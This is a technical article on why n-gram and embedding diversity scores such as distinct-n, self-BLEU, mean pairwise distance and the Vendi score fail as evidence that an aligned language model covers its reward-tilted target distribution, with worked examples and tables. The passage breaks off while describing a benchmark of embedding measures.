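# Why n-gram and embedding diversity scores fail as evidence of distributional coverage

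## What it means for a text sampler to cover its target

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so asking twice usually gives two different answers. After training a model on large collections of text, developers usually align it before putting it into use, which means shifting its probabilities toward answers that people like or that a checker accepts. Many researchers worry that this shift also narrows the model, so that it gives only a few of the kinds of good answer it gave before. To show that a method avoids this, they often report a diversity score for a batch of outputs: the share of word sequences that are different (distinct-n), the word overlap between outputs (self-BLEU), or the distances between the outputs' embeddings, which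 are vectors computed by a neural network.

"Narrower" has to be judged against a target distribution, which specifies how often the aligned model should produce each text. For example, the model should give one answer when asked for the capital of France but be able to give a great many when asked for a bedtime story.

### The reward-tilted target

The base model, which is the model before alignment, gives text x the probability a(x). Everything here also depends on the prompt, which the notation leaves out. The developer then supplies a reward r(x), a number that rates how good x is. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which of two texts people would prefer, or from a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

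Maximising the reward alone goes wrong even when the reward is flawless. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best text, or on the few best if there is a tie. Better search does not help, because the objective does not reward variety. With a pass/fail reward, repeating one correct answer forever earns the same reward as giving every correct answer in its natural proportion.

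The usual remedy in reinforcement learning (RL) is a penalty for moving away from the base model. If q(x) is the distribution of the model in training, the objective becomes

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β·KL(q||a)

where E_q is the average over texts drawn from q, and KL(q||a) = Σ q(x)·log(q(x)/a(x)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q and a are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of departing from the base model. This objective has a single best distribution, the reward-tilted target

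p(x) = a(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes three lines:

```
KL(q||p) = E_q[ log q(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β ] + log Z
         = KL(q||a) − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z
         = log Z − J(q)/β
```

Neither Z nor β depends on q, so raising J(q) is the same as lowering KL(q||p), which reaches zero only when q equals p. Dymetman (2026) makes this argument in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that RL with a KL penalty is best seen as an attempt to match a distribution.

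In the target, two texts with equal reward have the same probability ratio as in the base model. With a pass/fail reward and β close to zero, the target is therefore nearly the base model with the failing texts removed and the passing texts in their original proportions. The share of passing texts in the target depends on the base model's pass rate as well as on β. In Dymetman's calculation, for 90% of the target's texts to pass, β must be about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time.

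Coverage concerns only how well a sampler approximates its target p, and p may itself be a poor target. If the base model rarely produces some worthwhile kind of answer, the tilted target may also give it little probability. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from approximating it, and note that either can fail without the other.

### Modes, coverage and spurious modes

Suppose someone asks a model for something to do on a rainy Sunday. Good kinds of answer are watching a film, baking, visiting a museum and playing a board game, while a picnic in the park is a bad one. The base model gives these five kinds probabilities of 32%, 24%, 16%, 8% and 20%, in that order. The reward is 1 for the good kinds and 0 for the picnic, and β is 0.25, so the tilt multiplies the weight of each good answer by e⁴, or about 55. The first row of the table shows the target probabilities after normalisation.

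| Distribution | Film | Baking | Museum | Board game | Picnic | KL(p\|\|q) | KL(q\|\|p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 39.8 | 29.9 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model used as it is | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Narrow sampler | 57.0 | 42.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.35 |

A sampler is the trained model or generation-time procedure that produces the texts, and q(x) is its distribution. A mode is a group of texts that are equivalent for the purpose at hand and that together hold a substantial share of the target's probability. Here, the four good kinds of answer are modes. A different purpose can call for different modes. Someone planning a games evening would want to split the board-game answers into chess, cards and so on, and would then be asking whether the same sampler covers each of those.

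Coverage is the degree to which q gives each mode about the same probability as p does. The narrow sampler in the table suggests a board game once in a thousand answers, while the target does so once in ten, so the sampler has effectively lost that mode. The base model produces all four modes in the right proportions to one another, but a fifth of its answers are picnics. These form a spurious mode, which is a group of texts that the sampler produces often and the target hardly ever does.

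"Coverage" has narrower meanings in related research. In work on mathematical reasoning, it often means the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), it concerns the probability of optimal responses. A sampler could do well by either measure while using only one of several solution methods.

### Forward and reverse KL

The last two columns of the table measure the mismatch in two directions. Both assume that within each kind of answer the sampler's texts have the same relative probabilities as the target's, so only the five totals matter. Forward KL, KL(p||q) = Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x)), averages over texts from the target, so a text that is likely under p and rare under q contributes a large term. If q gives such a text zero probability, forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL, KL(q||p), averages over the sampler's own texts,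 so its large terms come from texts that the sampler produces and the target makes very unlikely. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, notes that a text the sampler never produces adds nothing to reverse KL, whatever its probability under the target.

Losing a mode therefore adds little to reverse KL. If a sampler drops some modes and keeps the rest in proportion, its reverse KL is −log of the share of the target that it kept. Dropping the board games entirely gives a reverse KL of about 0.10. As a result, the narrow sampler in the table is closer to the target than the base model is by reverse KL, though it is much further away by forward KL.

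*TMPO* overstates the asymmetry between forward and reverse KL, though. It uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound, to show that if forward KL is below δ, no item's probability is off by more than √(δ/2), and it presents this as a guarantee that reverse KL cannot offer. But Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions, so a reverse KL of 0.005 also guarantees that no mode's probability is off by more than five percentage points. The two directions behave differently when the divergence is not small, which is probably the normal case for language models.

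Reverse KL, like forward KL, has its only minimum at the target p, so minimising it does not by itself explain why RL loses modes, though *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) comes close to saying that it does. The direction of the KL can matter only if something else keeps the sampler away from p. Dymetman attributes this mainly to the limits of the model family. A model can learn to emit one correct text by memorising it word by word, but matching the target requires the right probabilities at every point where texts branch, and for some targets no ordinary word-by-word model can do this.

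Dymetman's small example has five possible answers, three of them correct, whose target probabilities approach 20%, 44% and 36% as β approaches 0. One candidate sampler is correct 93% of the time and keeps those proportions among the correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on the answer with the 36% target. Once β is small enough (below about 0.06, calculated from his figures), the second sampler has the higher J. So if the true target is out of reach, a slight gain in correctness can outweigh a severe loss of coverage. Dymetman describes the extension to actual language models as a qualitative prediction, which is enough reason to check coverage.

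Collapse may not require a limited model family. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves a collapse result in a setting with a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients, which rules out both a poor model family and sampling noise as causes. The penalty must be weak for the reward to improve much, and a weak penalty strongly counteracts this collapse only after the probability of optimal responses has fallen exponentially.

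Some researchers already interpret the two directions of KL separately. *ARMOR* (2026) uses reverse KL as the training penalty and tracks forward KL to check whether the model still covers a reference model. The reference is an earlier model, not a reward-tilted target, but the same reasoning applies.

Developers do not always want coverage. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one in mathematical reasoning experiments. The proposed explanation is that forward KL kept the model too random for the task. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the single best output, though they add that a full distribution still helps in measuring uncertainty. A developer who wants only one good answer has no reason to claim coverage.

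### Ways of approximating the target

Several families of sampler exist because p is easy to write down but hard to draw from. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) divides them into methods that train a new model and methods that change how the base model generates.

- RL with a KL penalty trains the model on the objective J above, and so minimises reverse KL.
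- Distributional policy gradients, which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied to controlling language models, weight each sampled text by how much likelier it is under the target than under the distribution that produced it, and so minimise forward KL.
- GFlowNet fine-tuning, the method of Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, trains a model to produce each text with probability proportional to a reward; if that reward is a(x)·exp(r(x)/β), the model is aiming at the reward-tilted target.
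- Sequential Monte Carlo leaves the base model's parameters alone and carries a population of unfinished texts through generation, copying those that look promising under the reward and dropping the others.

All four methods would arrive at p with unlimited capacity and computation. Go and colleagues note that, for the trained methods, the divergences they consider all have the same optimum when the model family contains the target, but different optima when it does not. Knowing which method was used is therefore not enough to tell whether the sampler covers the target. Hu and colleagues give the simple example of a model that has to produce random integers with equal probability. Rewarding every valid integer equally teaches the model to stay in range but does not encourage equal frequencies. After ordinary RL, the numbers were mostly valid but still badly skewed.

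### From a diversity score to a claim about coverage

Nobody can count the frequencies of essays or stories the way they can with integers, so people use diversity scores instead. They infer from a high score that the sampler has not lost parts of its target.

Inferring coverage from a diversity score takes two steps, which can fail independently. The first step, from the score to variety of meaning, fails if outputs can differ in wording while saying the same thing. The second, from variety of meaning to coverage, fails if a sampler can say many different things and still neglect some modes or invent others. In the rainy-Sunday example, picnics add variety but not coverage. Human judgements of whether texts differ in meaning can test the first step. Testing the second requires information about the target distribution p, but distinct-n, self-BLEU and embedding spread use only the outputs.

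The history of the two word-based scores makes the gap less surprising. Distinct-n comes from Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, who wanted dialogue models to give fewer stock replies such as "I don't know". On film dialogue, four such replies made up 32% of their baseline's output. They counted the different words and word pairs across replies to many different messages, then divided by the total number of words to avoid favouring long replies. They wanted one interesting reply per message, so they were not measuring the range of replies to any single message. They also report in a footnote that another technique for diversifying the output increased variety of wording but not of meaning, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

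Self-BLEU was at least intended to measure something closer to coverage. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Texygen*, a benchmark for text generators, to detect mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network and often end up producing near-copies of a few samples. High overlap among a generator's outputs is a sensible warning sign of this. To test fit to a known distribution, however, Zhu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as the true source of text, then measured how improbable the generated texts were under that source and how improbable held-out texts were under the generator. The first measure penalises the same kind of error as reverse KL, and the second the same kind as forward KL. The two could disagree sharply. One model, TextGAN, scored best on the first and, during pretraining, worst on the second. Zhu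 and colleagues computed Self-BLEU only for models trained on real image captions, where the true distribution is unknown, so *Texygen* never compared the score with fit to a known target.

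## What distinct-n and self-BLEU compute

Distinct-n and self-BLEU both count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. (Many programs count tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, but whole words are easier to follow.) Neither score accounts for what the words mean.

### Distinct-n

Distinct-n is a single ratio:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams in the set) / (total number of n-grams in the set)

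Suppose a user asks a model four times to suggest a pet. Set 1 contains four replies with one meaning:

- You should get a cat
- Try adopting some feline
- Kittens make great companions
- Why not bring home kitty

Set 2 names four animals in one template: "You should get a cat", then the same sentence with "dog", "fish" and "parrot".

Set 1 has 18 words and none repeats, so its distinct-1 is 18/18 = 1.0. Set 2 has 20 words but only eight different ones, because "you", "should", "get" and "a" occur four times each, so its distinct-1 is 8/20 = 0.40. Set 1 also scores higher on distinct-2, which counts word pairs, with 14/14 = 1.0 compared to 7/16 = 0.44 for Set 2. Set 1 gets the maximum score on both metrics even though all its replies recommend a cat, and Set 2 gets less than half that score while recommending four different animals.

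Papers differ in which divisor they use. Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words even when counting pairs, and *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) does the same. With that divisor, distinct-2 is 14/18 = 0.78 for Set 1 and 7/20 = 0.35 for Set 2. The maximum is below 1 and depends on reply length, because a four-word reply contains only three pairs.

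### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a score from machine translation that compares a translation with one or more reference translations. Self-BLEU takes each generated text in turn, uses the other generated texts as its references, and averages the resulting BLEU scores. A lower average means less shared wording. The usual formula, with n-grams of up to four words, is

```
BLEU = BP · exp( (log p1 + log p2 + log p3 + log p4) / 4 )
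BP   = min( 1, exp(1 − r/c) )
```

Here p_n is the n-gram precision, the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the references. The exponential of the average logarithm is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty, which depends on the text length c and the reference length r.

To score "You should get a cat" from Set 2, self-BLEU uses the dog, fish and parrot replies as references. Four of the reply's five words occur in a reference, as do three of its four pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word sequences. The product of these precisions is 0.2, and its fourth root is 0.67. All the replies have five words, so there is no brevity penalty. The other three replies score the same, so self-BLEU for Set 2 is 0.67. In Set 1 no two replies share a word, so every precision is zero and self-BLEU is 0, the best possible value. Self-BLEU therefore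 ranks the two sets the same way as distinct-1.

BLEU also limits the credit for repetition. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) explains that an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference that uses it most. A reply of "cat cat cat cat" gets credit for at most one "cat" if no reference uses the word more than once.

In translation, the brevity penalty stops a system from getting high precision by leaving out the hard parts, but in self-BLEU it can make a batch look more diverse just because its replies differ in length. If a batch consists of "Get a pet cat" and "You should really get a pet cat", every n-gram in the short reply also occurs in the long one, yet the penalty e^(1−7/4) reduces the short reply's score from 1.0 to 0.47. This matters most in small batches, since programs usually take the reference length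 r from the reference closest in length, and a large batch is likely to contain a close one.

Short texts can also produce precisions of zero. "Why not get a kitty" and "You should get a cat" share two words out of five and one pair out of four, but no sequence of three or more words. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so plain BLEU gives them a score of 0, the same as replies with no words in common. Smoothing methods replace the zeros with small positive numbers. One method adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the one for single words, which gives these two replies a score of 0.34. Exponential smoothing, which *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) identifies as the default in the widely used sacreBLEU, counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter of a match and so on, and gives 0.21. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) warns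 that such variants can score the same text differently.

BLEU scores also depend on how the text is split into words. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one translation system's output under several common ways of splitting it and found differences of up to 1.8 points on BLEU's 100-point scale. He wrote the scoring tool sacreBLEU partly so that researchers could report their settings in a short standard string.

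Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, looked for a standard implementation of self-BLEU, found none, and saw very large differences between the versions in different papers. He also reports that the original code appears to include each sentence among its own references. If it did so for every sentence, every n-gram would match and self-BLEU would be 1 for any batch. Zhu and colleagues published values as low as 0.41, so their calculation cannot always have done this, but the uncertainty is a good reason not to compare self-BLEU figures across papers.

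### Why longer texts score lower on distinct-n

Imagine a source that draws each word independently from a list of V words, all equally likely. The probability that a particular word is missing from C draws is (1 − 1/V)^C. Adding up over all V words, the expected number of different words is

E[N] = V·(1 − (1 − 1/V)^C)

and expected distinct-1 is E[N]/C. With V = 1,000, this is about 0.95 for 100 tokens, 0.63 for 1,000 and 0.10 for 10,000. The source is the same in all three cases. Every extra token adds one to the denominator, but it adds to the numerator only if the word has not appeared before. The division by total words, intended as a correction for length, therefore ends up favouring short replies.

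*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) notes that psychologists had run into this problem decades earlier, when they used the same ratio to study children's speech and children who talked more got lower scores.

Shaib and colleagues measured the effect on real model outputs in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024). They sampled 500 news articles, collected summaries of them from six instruction-tuned models, and computed n-gram diversity. This score is the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4 over the concatenated texts, so its maximum is 4.

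| Text | Average length in words | N-gram diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.64 |
| First three sentences of the same articles | 76 | 3.04 |
| Human-written summaries | 52 | 3.16 |
| StableLM summaries | 133 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 3.12 |

Cutting the journalists' articles down to their opening sentences raised the score by 0.40, nearly as much as the gap between StableLM and GPT-4. StableLM wrote the longest summaries of the six models and GPT-4 the shortest, so we can't tell from the table how much of that gap comes from length.

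The ranking of models can change when their outputs are cut to the same length. Shaib and colleagues cut all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest one, then measured how much the compression program gzip could shrink them, since repetitive text compresses better. Before the cut, full articles compressed by a factor of 2.62 and their opening sentences by 2.37. Afterwards, both compressed by 2.27. StableLM was the most repetitive model before the cut, and Llama-2 was the most repetitive after it. However, truncation discards any repetition late in a text, and adding a model with shorter outputs means recomputing all the scores.

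Scores can differ even when lengths match. On a second news dataset, summaries by FlanT5 and by people both averaged about 21 words, but the model's summaries scored 2.74 and the human ones 3.21. When lengths are equal, a difference in scores shows that one batch repeats its wording more than the other.

### Expectation-adjusted distinct

Liu and colleagues propose dividing by the expected number of different words instead of the total number of words. Ideally the expectation would come from the actual distribution of the language, but that is hard to compute, so they use the source with equally likely words as an upper bound. The result is expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD:

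EAD = N / ( V·(1 − (1 − 1/V)^C) )

where N is the number of different tokens in the set. For the 1,000-word source, with V set to 1,000, the expected EAD is 1.0 at every length, which is exactly what we want.

In practice nobody knows the right V. Liu and colleagues recommend 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT, when comparing methods. With that value, the 1,000-word source gets an expected EAD of about 0.95, 0.64 and 0.12 at the three lengths, so most of the dependence on length returns. EAD probably does better on real text than on this artificial source because new rare words keep appearing as a sample of real text grows. Liu and colleagues report that EAD stays steady with length on large open-domain collections such as film subtitles, but falls for longer texts on Twitter. They suggest checking its behaviour on the training data before using it.

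For large pools, the choice of V affects EAD even above about 30,000, although they state that the exact value matters little there. With 65,500 tokens, doubling V from 30,522 lowers EAD by about a third under the formula.

The adjustment does almost nothing for small pools, so scores for a handful of answers to one prompt still depend on length. If C is much smaller than V, the expected number of different words is close to C, and EAD is close to distinct-1. Ten answers of 50 tokens contain 500 tokens, the expected number of different words is 496, and the score changes by less than 1%. The adjustment is large at the scale on which Liu and colleagues tested it. For one dialogue method, evaluated on about 5,800 replies averaging 11 words, it raised the score from 3.96% to 9.63%.

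Liu and colleagues tested EAD against human judgement by asking crowdworkers to rate sets of 15 replies from ten dialogue methods. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for distinct-1. On film subtitles the two were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.62. Ten methods is a small sample for such a comparison. The instructions may also have favoured EAD, because they told the workers that it is harder to add new words to longer sentences and asked them to judge diversity relative to length. The workers rated only lexical diversity, so the result doesn't show whether EAD tracks diversity of meaning. In the pet example EAD changes nothing, with scores of 1.00 for Set 1 and 0.40 for Set 2.

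### Set size and the number of references

The scores depend on the number of texts as well as their length. The table gives the expected scores for a sampler with 100 stock replies, all equally likely and equally long, with no word repeated within or between them.

| Replies drawn | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU with all other replies as references | Self-BLEU averaged over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
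| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The sampler looks almost perfectly diverse with five draws and collapsed with a thousand. In ordinary self-BLEU, a reply scores 1 if the batch contains even one duplicate of it, and a bigger batch makes a duplicate more likely. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* instead computes BLEU for every pair of replies and averages the results. The expected value of this average is the same for any number of draws, because it depends only on how two random replies compare.

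Extra references raise BLEU scores even without duplicates, because different references can match different parts of a text. For example, the replies "You should consider fish" and "Maybe get a cat" together contain every word of "You should get a cat" and three of its four adjacent word pairs. A BLEU score that counts only words and pairs is 0.87 for that reply against both references together, but averages 0.43 against each one separately. Post found the same effect in translation, where one English–Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

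The number of comparisons in self-BLEU grows with the square of the number of texts, so researchers have a practical reason to score a smaller set. For about 50,000 instructions, Shaib and colleagues estimated running times of 48 to 800 hours for self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores. Scoring a subsample takes less time, but the subsample has to be the same size for every model compared.

### Saturation

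Once no n-gram repeats, distinct-n is 1 and self-BLEU is 0, and further differences between the replies don't change either score. Suppose Set 3 contains "You should get a cat", "Try adopting some puppy", "Goldfish make great companions" and "Why not bring home parrots". These replies suggest four different animals, and again no word repeats, so Set 3 scores 1.0 on distinct-1 and 0 on self-BLEU. Set 1, which suggests only cats, gets the same scores, as would 18 different words picked at random.

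Whether a score is near one of its limits depends largely on n. At 10,000 tokens, the 1,000-word source has a distinct-1 of 0.10 but a distinct-2 of about 0.995, because there are a million possible word pairs. In Zhu and colleagues' results for image captions, self-BLEU with n-grams of up to two words is between 0.92 and 0.97 for all six models, so it hardly separates them. With n-grams of up to five words, the range is 0.41 to 0.78.

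Shaib and colleagues' news summaries are close to the other limit, with self-BLEU between 0 and 0.047 for the six models and at most 0.002 for four of them. They found that self-BLEU, unlike the distinct-n family, correlated little with length, and they recommend reporting it alongside other scores. But this is weak evidence that self-BLEU is unaffected by length, because a score that is almost always zero has little room to correlate with anything.

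### Which texts go into the pool

These values are near zero because each summary was about a different article, and summaries of different articles seldom share four-word sequences. Buzzard instead computed self-BLEU over five paraphrases of the same question, then averaged over questions, and got 0.60 and 0.82 for two generation settings. The tasks and models differ, so the numbers are not comparable, but comparing outputs for the same input rather than for different inputs would alone produce a large gap.

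Researchers use the same name for the result whether they pool n-grams within a single text, across several samples for one prompt, or across prompts. Suppose a sampler has only one answer for each prompt. It always answers a request for a pet suggestion with "You should get a cat", a dessert with "Bake some lemon biscuits", a holiday with "Visit Lisbon next spring", and a novel with "Read Middlemarch first".

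- Within the pet reply, distinct-1 is 5/5 = 1.0. Pooling within a text detects a model that gets stuck repeating a phrase, and this reply has no such fault.
- Across four samples for the pet prompt, distinct-1 is 5/20 = 0.25 and self-BLEU is 1.0, which correctly shows that the sampler never varies.
- Across the four prompts, with one reply each, distinct-1 is 16/16 = 1.0 and self-BLEU is 0.

Coverage concerns the distribution of answers to a given prompt, so only samples from the same prompt can provide evidence about it. One reply per prompt doesn't show how a second reply would differ. Pooling replies across prompts suited Li and colleagues' search for stock replies. But *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) also pools across prompts, computing self-BLEU over 10,000 continuations of different text openings, and interprets a lower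 score as better diversity.

Recent work on aligned models more often holds the prompt fixed. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) defines diversity over a group of outputs drawn independently for one prompt, and its pilot experiment uses ten per prompt. A single prompt's outputs are the right pool for studying coverage, but with only ten of them, duplicate n-grams are rarer and distinct-n is closer to its maximum than in a larger pool.

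## What the spread of embeddings computes

Embedding scores compare vectors instead of words, so two replies with no words in common can still count as similar. Whether they do depends on the encoder, the neural network that produces the vectors. A formula then reduces the distances between the vectors to a single number. The most common formula, mean pairwise distance, discards most of the information needed to understand the modes, even with a perfect encoder.

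### From a text to a vector

A sentence encoder splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each one. These vectors depend on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The encoder then produces one vector for the whole text. Many encoders average the token vectors, which is called mean pooling. Models in the BERT family can instead use the vector of a special marker token that represents the whole sentence, as *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) describes. Either way, a given encoder produces the same number of coordinates however long the text is. The small encoder MiniLM, for example, produces 384.

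Developers usually train these encoders on pairs of texts, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors of length one, the cosine is the inner product u·v, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so it runs from 0 to 2.

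*Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives an example with hand-picked vectors in two dimensions: "cancer therapy" at (1, 0), "tumor treatment" at (0.8, 0.6) and "weather forecast" at (0, 1). The two medical phrases are 0.2 apart. The weather phrase is 1.0 from the first and 0.4 from the second. Mean pairwise distance is the average of these three distances, or 0.53.

### Mean pairwise distance

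For n texts with unit vectors u₁ to uₙ, the score is

D = (2 / (n(n−1))) · Σ_{i<j} (1 − u_i·u_j)

Some papers instead report the average cosine, which is 1 − D. *Improving Diversity of Commonsense Generation by Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2024) calls this average self-cosSim and presents it as a measure of semantic diversity. Hu and colleagues use mean pairwise distance to evaluate their GFlowNet-trained sampler.

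The score has a much simpler form. Let u and v be the vectors of two independent draws from the same sampler, and let m = E[u] be the sampler's average vector. Because the draws are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

E[1 − u·v] = 1 − E[u]·E[v] = 1 − |m|²

A similar identity holds for a finite sample with average vector m̄. The squared length of the sum of the vectors is n, from each vector multiplied by itself, plus the inner products of all the different pairs. Rearranging gives

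```
|m̄|² = ( n + Σ_{i≠j} u_i·u_j ) / n²
D    = ( n / (n−1) ) · ( 1 − |m̄|² )
```

*Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) derives an equivalent result in a study of how encoders learn. In the three-phrase example, the average vector is (0.60, 0.53) and its squared length is 0.644, so D is 3/2 × (1 − 0.644) = 0.53, as before.

The identity implies that the expected score is the same for any number of draws, which is one advantage over distinct-n and ordinary self-BLEU. Ten samples give a noisier estimate than a thousand, but not a systematically higher or lower one. This holds only if the average excludes each text's distance to itself, which is zero. The version that *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) calls IntDiv includes these zeros, which lowers the score by a tenth for a batch of ten.

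The identity also shows that D depends only on the length of the average vector, however many coordinates the encoder produces. This is its main weakness. A sampler's average vector can be equally short whether its texts' embeddings point in many directions or in a few that cancel out, and D is the same in both cases.

### Separation between modes and spread within them

Suppose a sampler has K equally likely modes. Let w be the average distance between two texts from the same mode, and b the average distance between texts from different modes. Two draws land in the same mode with probability 1/K, so

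D = w/K + b·(1 − 1/K)

A sampler with two modes that point in opposite directions, and no variation within either, has w = 0, b = 2 and D = 1.0. A sampler with ten modes at right angles to one another, again with no internal variation, has b = 1 and D = 0.90, so it scores lower even though it has more modes.

Right angles are a reasonable idealisation for unrelated texts. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the cosine between random directions in 384 dimensions is typically about 1/√384, or 0.05, in size. Exactly opposite modes are an extreme case, and answers to a single prompt usually share a topic, which brings them closer together. Even when modes are closer, D doesn't determine how many there are. Two modes 0.45 apart have D = 0.225, and so do ten modes 0.25 apart. Adding modes also has less and less effect on D. Going from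 ten perpendicular modes to a hundred raises it only from 0.90 to 0.99.

A sampler can lose half its modes without changing the score if the remaining modes become more varied. If the ten perpendicular modes have a within-mode distance of 0.2, D is 0.02 + 0.90 = 0.92. If five of them disappear and the within-mode distance in the other five rises to 0.6, D is 0.12 + 0.80 = 0.92. If the encoder responds to wording, some of that extra variation could be paraphrasing.

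This ambiguity affects real comparisons. In Zhang and colleagues' main task, a language model writes sentences that use a given set of concepts, such as dog, frisbee, throw and catch. They compare GPT-3.5-turbo under an ordinary prompt with their own method, which asks for different sentences and then selects a diverse set.

| Source of sentences | Distinct-4 | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
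| People | 0.910 | 0.327 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.537 | 0.067 |
| Diversity-seeking method | 0.885 | 0.165 |

The method of Zhang and colleagues nearly matches people on distinct-4 but gets only halfway to the human level on embedding distance. So the embedding score reflects a difference that the n-gram score mostly doesn't. But we can't tell from it whether the model's sentences describe fewer situations than people's do, or just as many with less variation in each.

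The same problem occurs with ordinary straight-line distance. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) place 16 points in a square with sides of length one. Stacking four points on each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a more even arrangement across the square gives 0.71. *Challenges of Generating Structurally Diverse Graphs* (2024) proves more generally that average distance always rises when any one distance grows, but may not rise when a duplicate is replaced with something new.

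### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to work as an effective number of different items, an idea they took from ecology. Its calculation starts from the n × n matrix S of similarities between texts, here their cosines, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of S/n are never negative and add up to one, so they can be treated like probabilities:

Vendi = exp( −Σ λ_i·log λ_i )

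When similarity is measured by cosine, each eigenvalue is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The exponential of these shares' entropy is the effective number of directions. The score is 1 if all n texts are identical and n if their embeddings are all at right angles to each other.

The table gives both scores for the four samplers above, assuming equally likely modes and a large sample. The Vendi score also depends on the number of directions in which samples vary within each mode, so the last two columns show it for one direction per mode and for twenty.

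| Sampler | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi, one direction | Vendi, twenty directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite modes, no internal variation | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten perpendicular modes, no internal variation | 0.90 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Ten perpendicular modes, within-mode distance 0.2 | 0.92 | 16.5 | 30.0 |
| Five perpendicular modes, within-mode distance 0.6 | 0.92 | 9.8 | 59.1 |

The Vendi score clearly separates the first two samplers, but it counts the two opposite modes as one. Both lie on the same line, and reversing a vector leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The same property probably explains why, in Mironov and Prokhorenkova's example of three points on a circle, moving the third point further from the other two lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916. That point was already more than a right angle from the first, so the move brought it closer to the first point's exact opposite.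 A similarity function that never goes below zero avoids this, and with a suitable one the two opposite modes score close to 2.

For the last two samplers, the result depends on how texts vary within each mode. Friedman and Dieng prove that when texts from different modes have zero similarity, the score is the effective number of modes multiplied by the geometric mean of the scores inside them. If the variation in each mode follows a single direction, the eigenvalues inside a mode are 1 − w and w. The score inside each mode is then 1.65 for the tighter modes and 1.96 for the looser ones, so the sampler with ten modes still scores higher than the one with five. Spreading the variation evenly over k directions multiplies these figures by k^w, and the sampler with five modes scores higher once k reaches four. Texts can vary in many more than four ways, so a high Vendi score doesn't show that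 a sampler has many modes.

The Vendi score is still sometimes an improvement on average dissimilarity. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. Average dissimilarity ranked a hidden Markov model, a fairly simple statistical generator, among the most diverse. The Vendi score ranked it last because the model's output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

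The Vendi score also depends on sample size when batches are small. It cannot exceed the number of texts, and ten draws from ten equally likely modes hit only about 6.5 of them on average. If there is no variation within the modes, the score cannot exceed the number of modes hit, so it will usually be well below 10. Vendi scores, like distinct-n, are therefore comparable only between batches of the same size.

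### Testing 21 measures on data with known structure

The most systematic comparison so far is EmbDivBench, a benchmark that Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, built to test 21 embedding measures. They separate diversity into three components and build sequences of five datasets in which only one component changes:

- Variety is the number of categories, which rises from 10 to 50.
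- Balance is how evenly the items fall into 50 categories. At the most uneven level, one category holds half the items.
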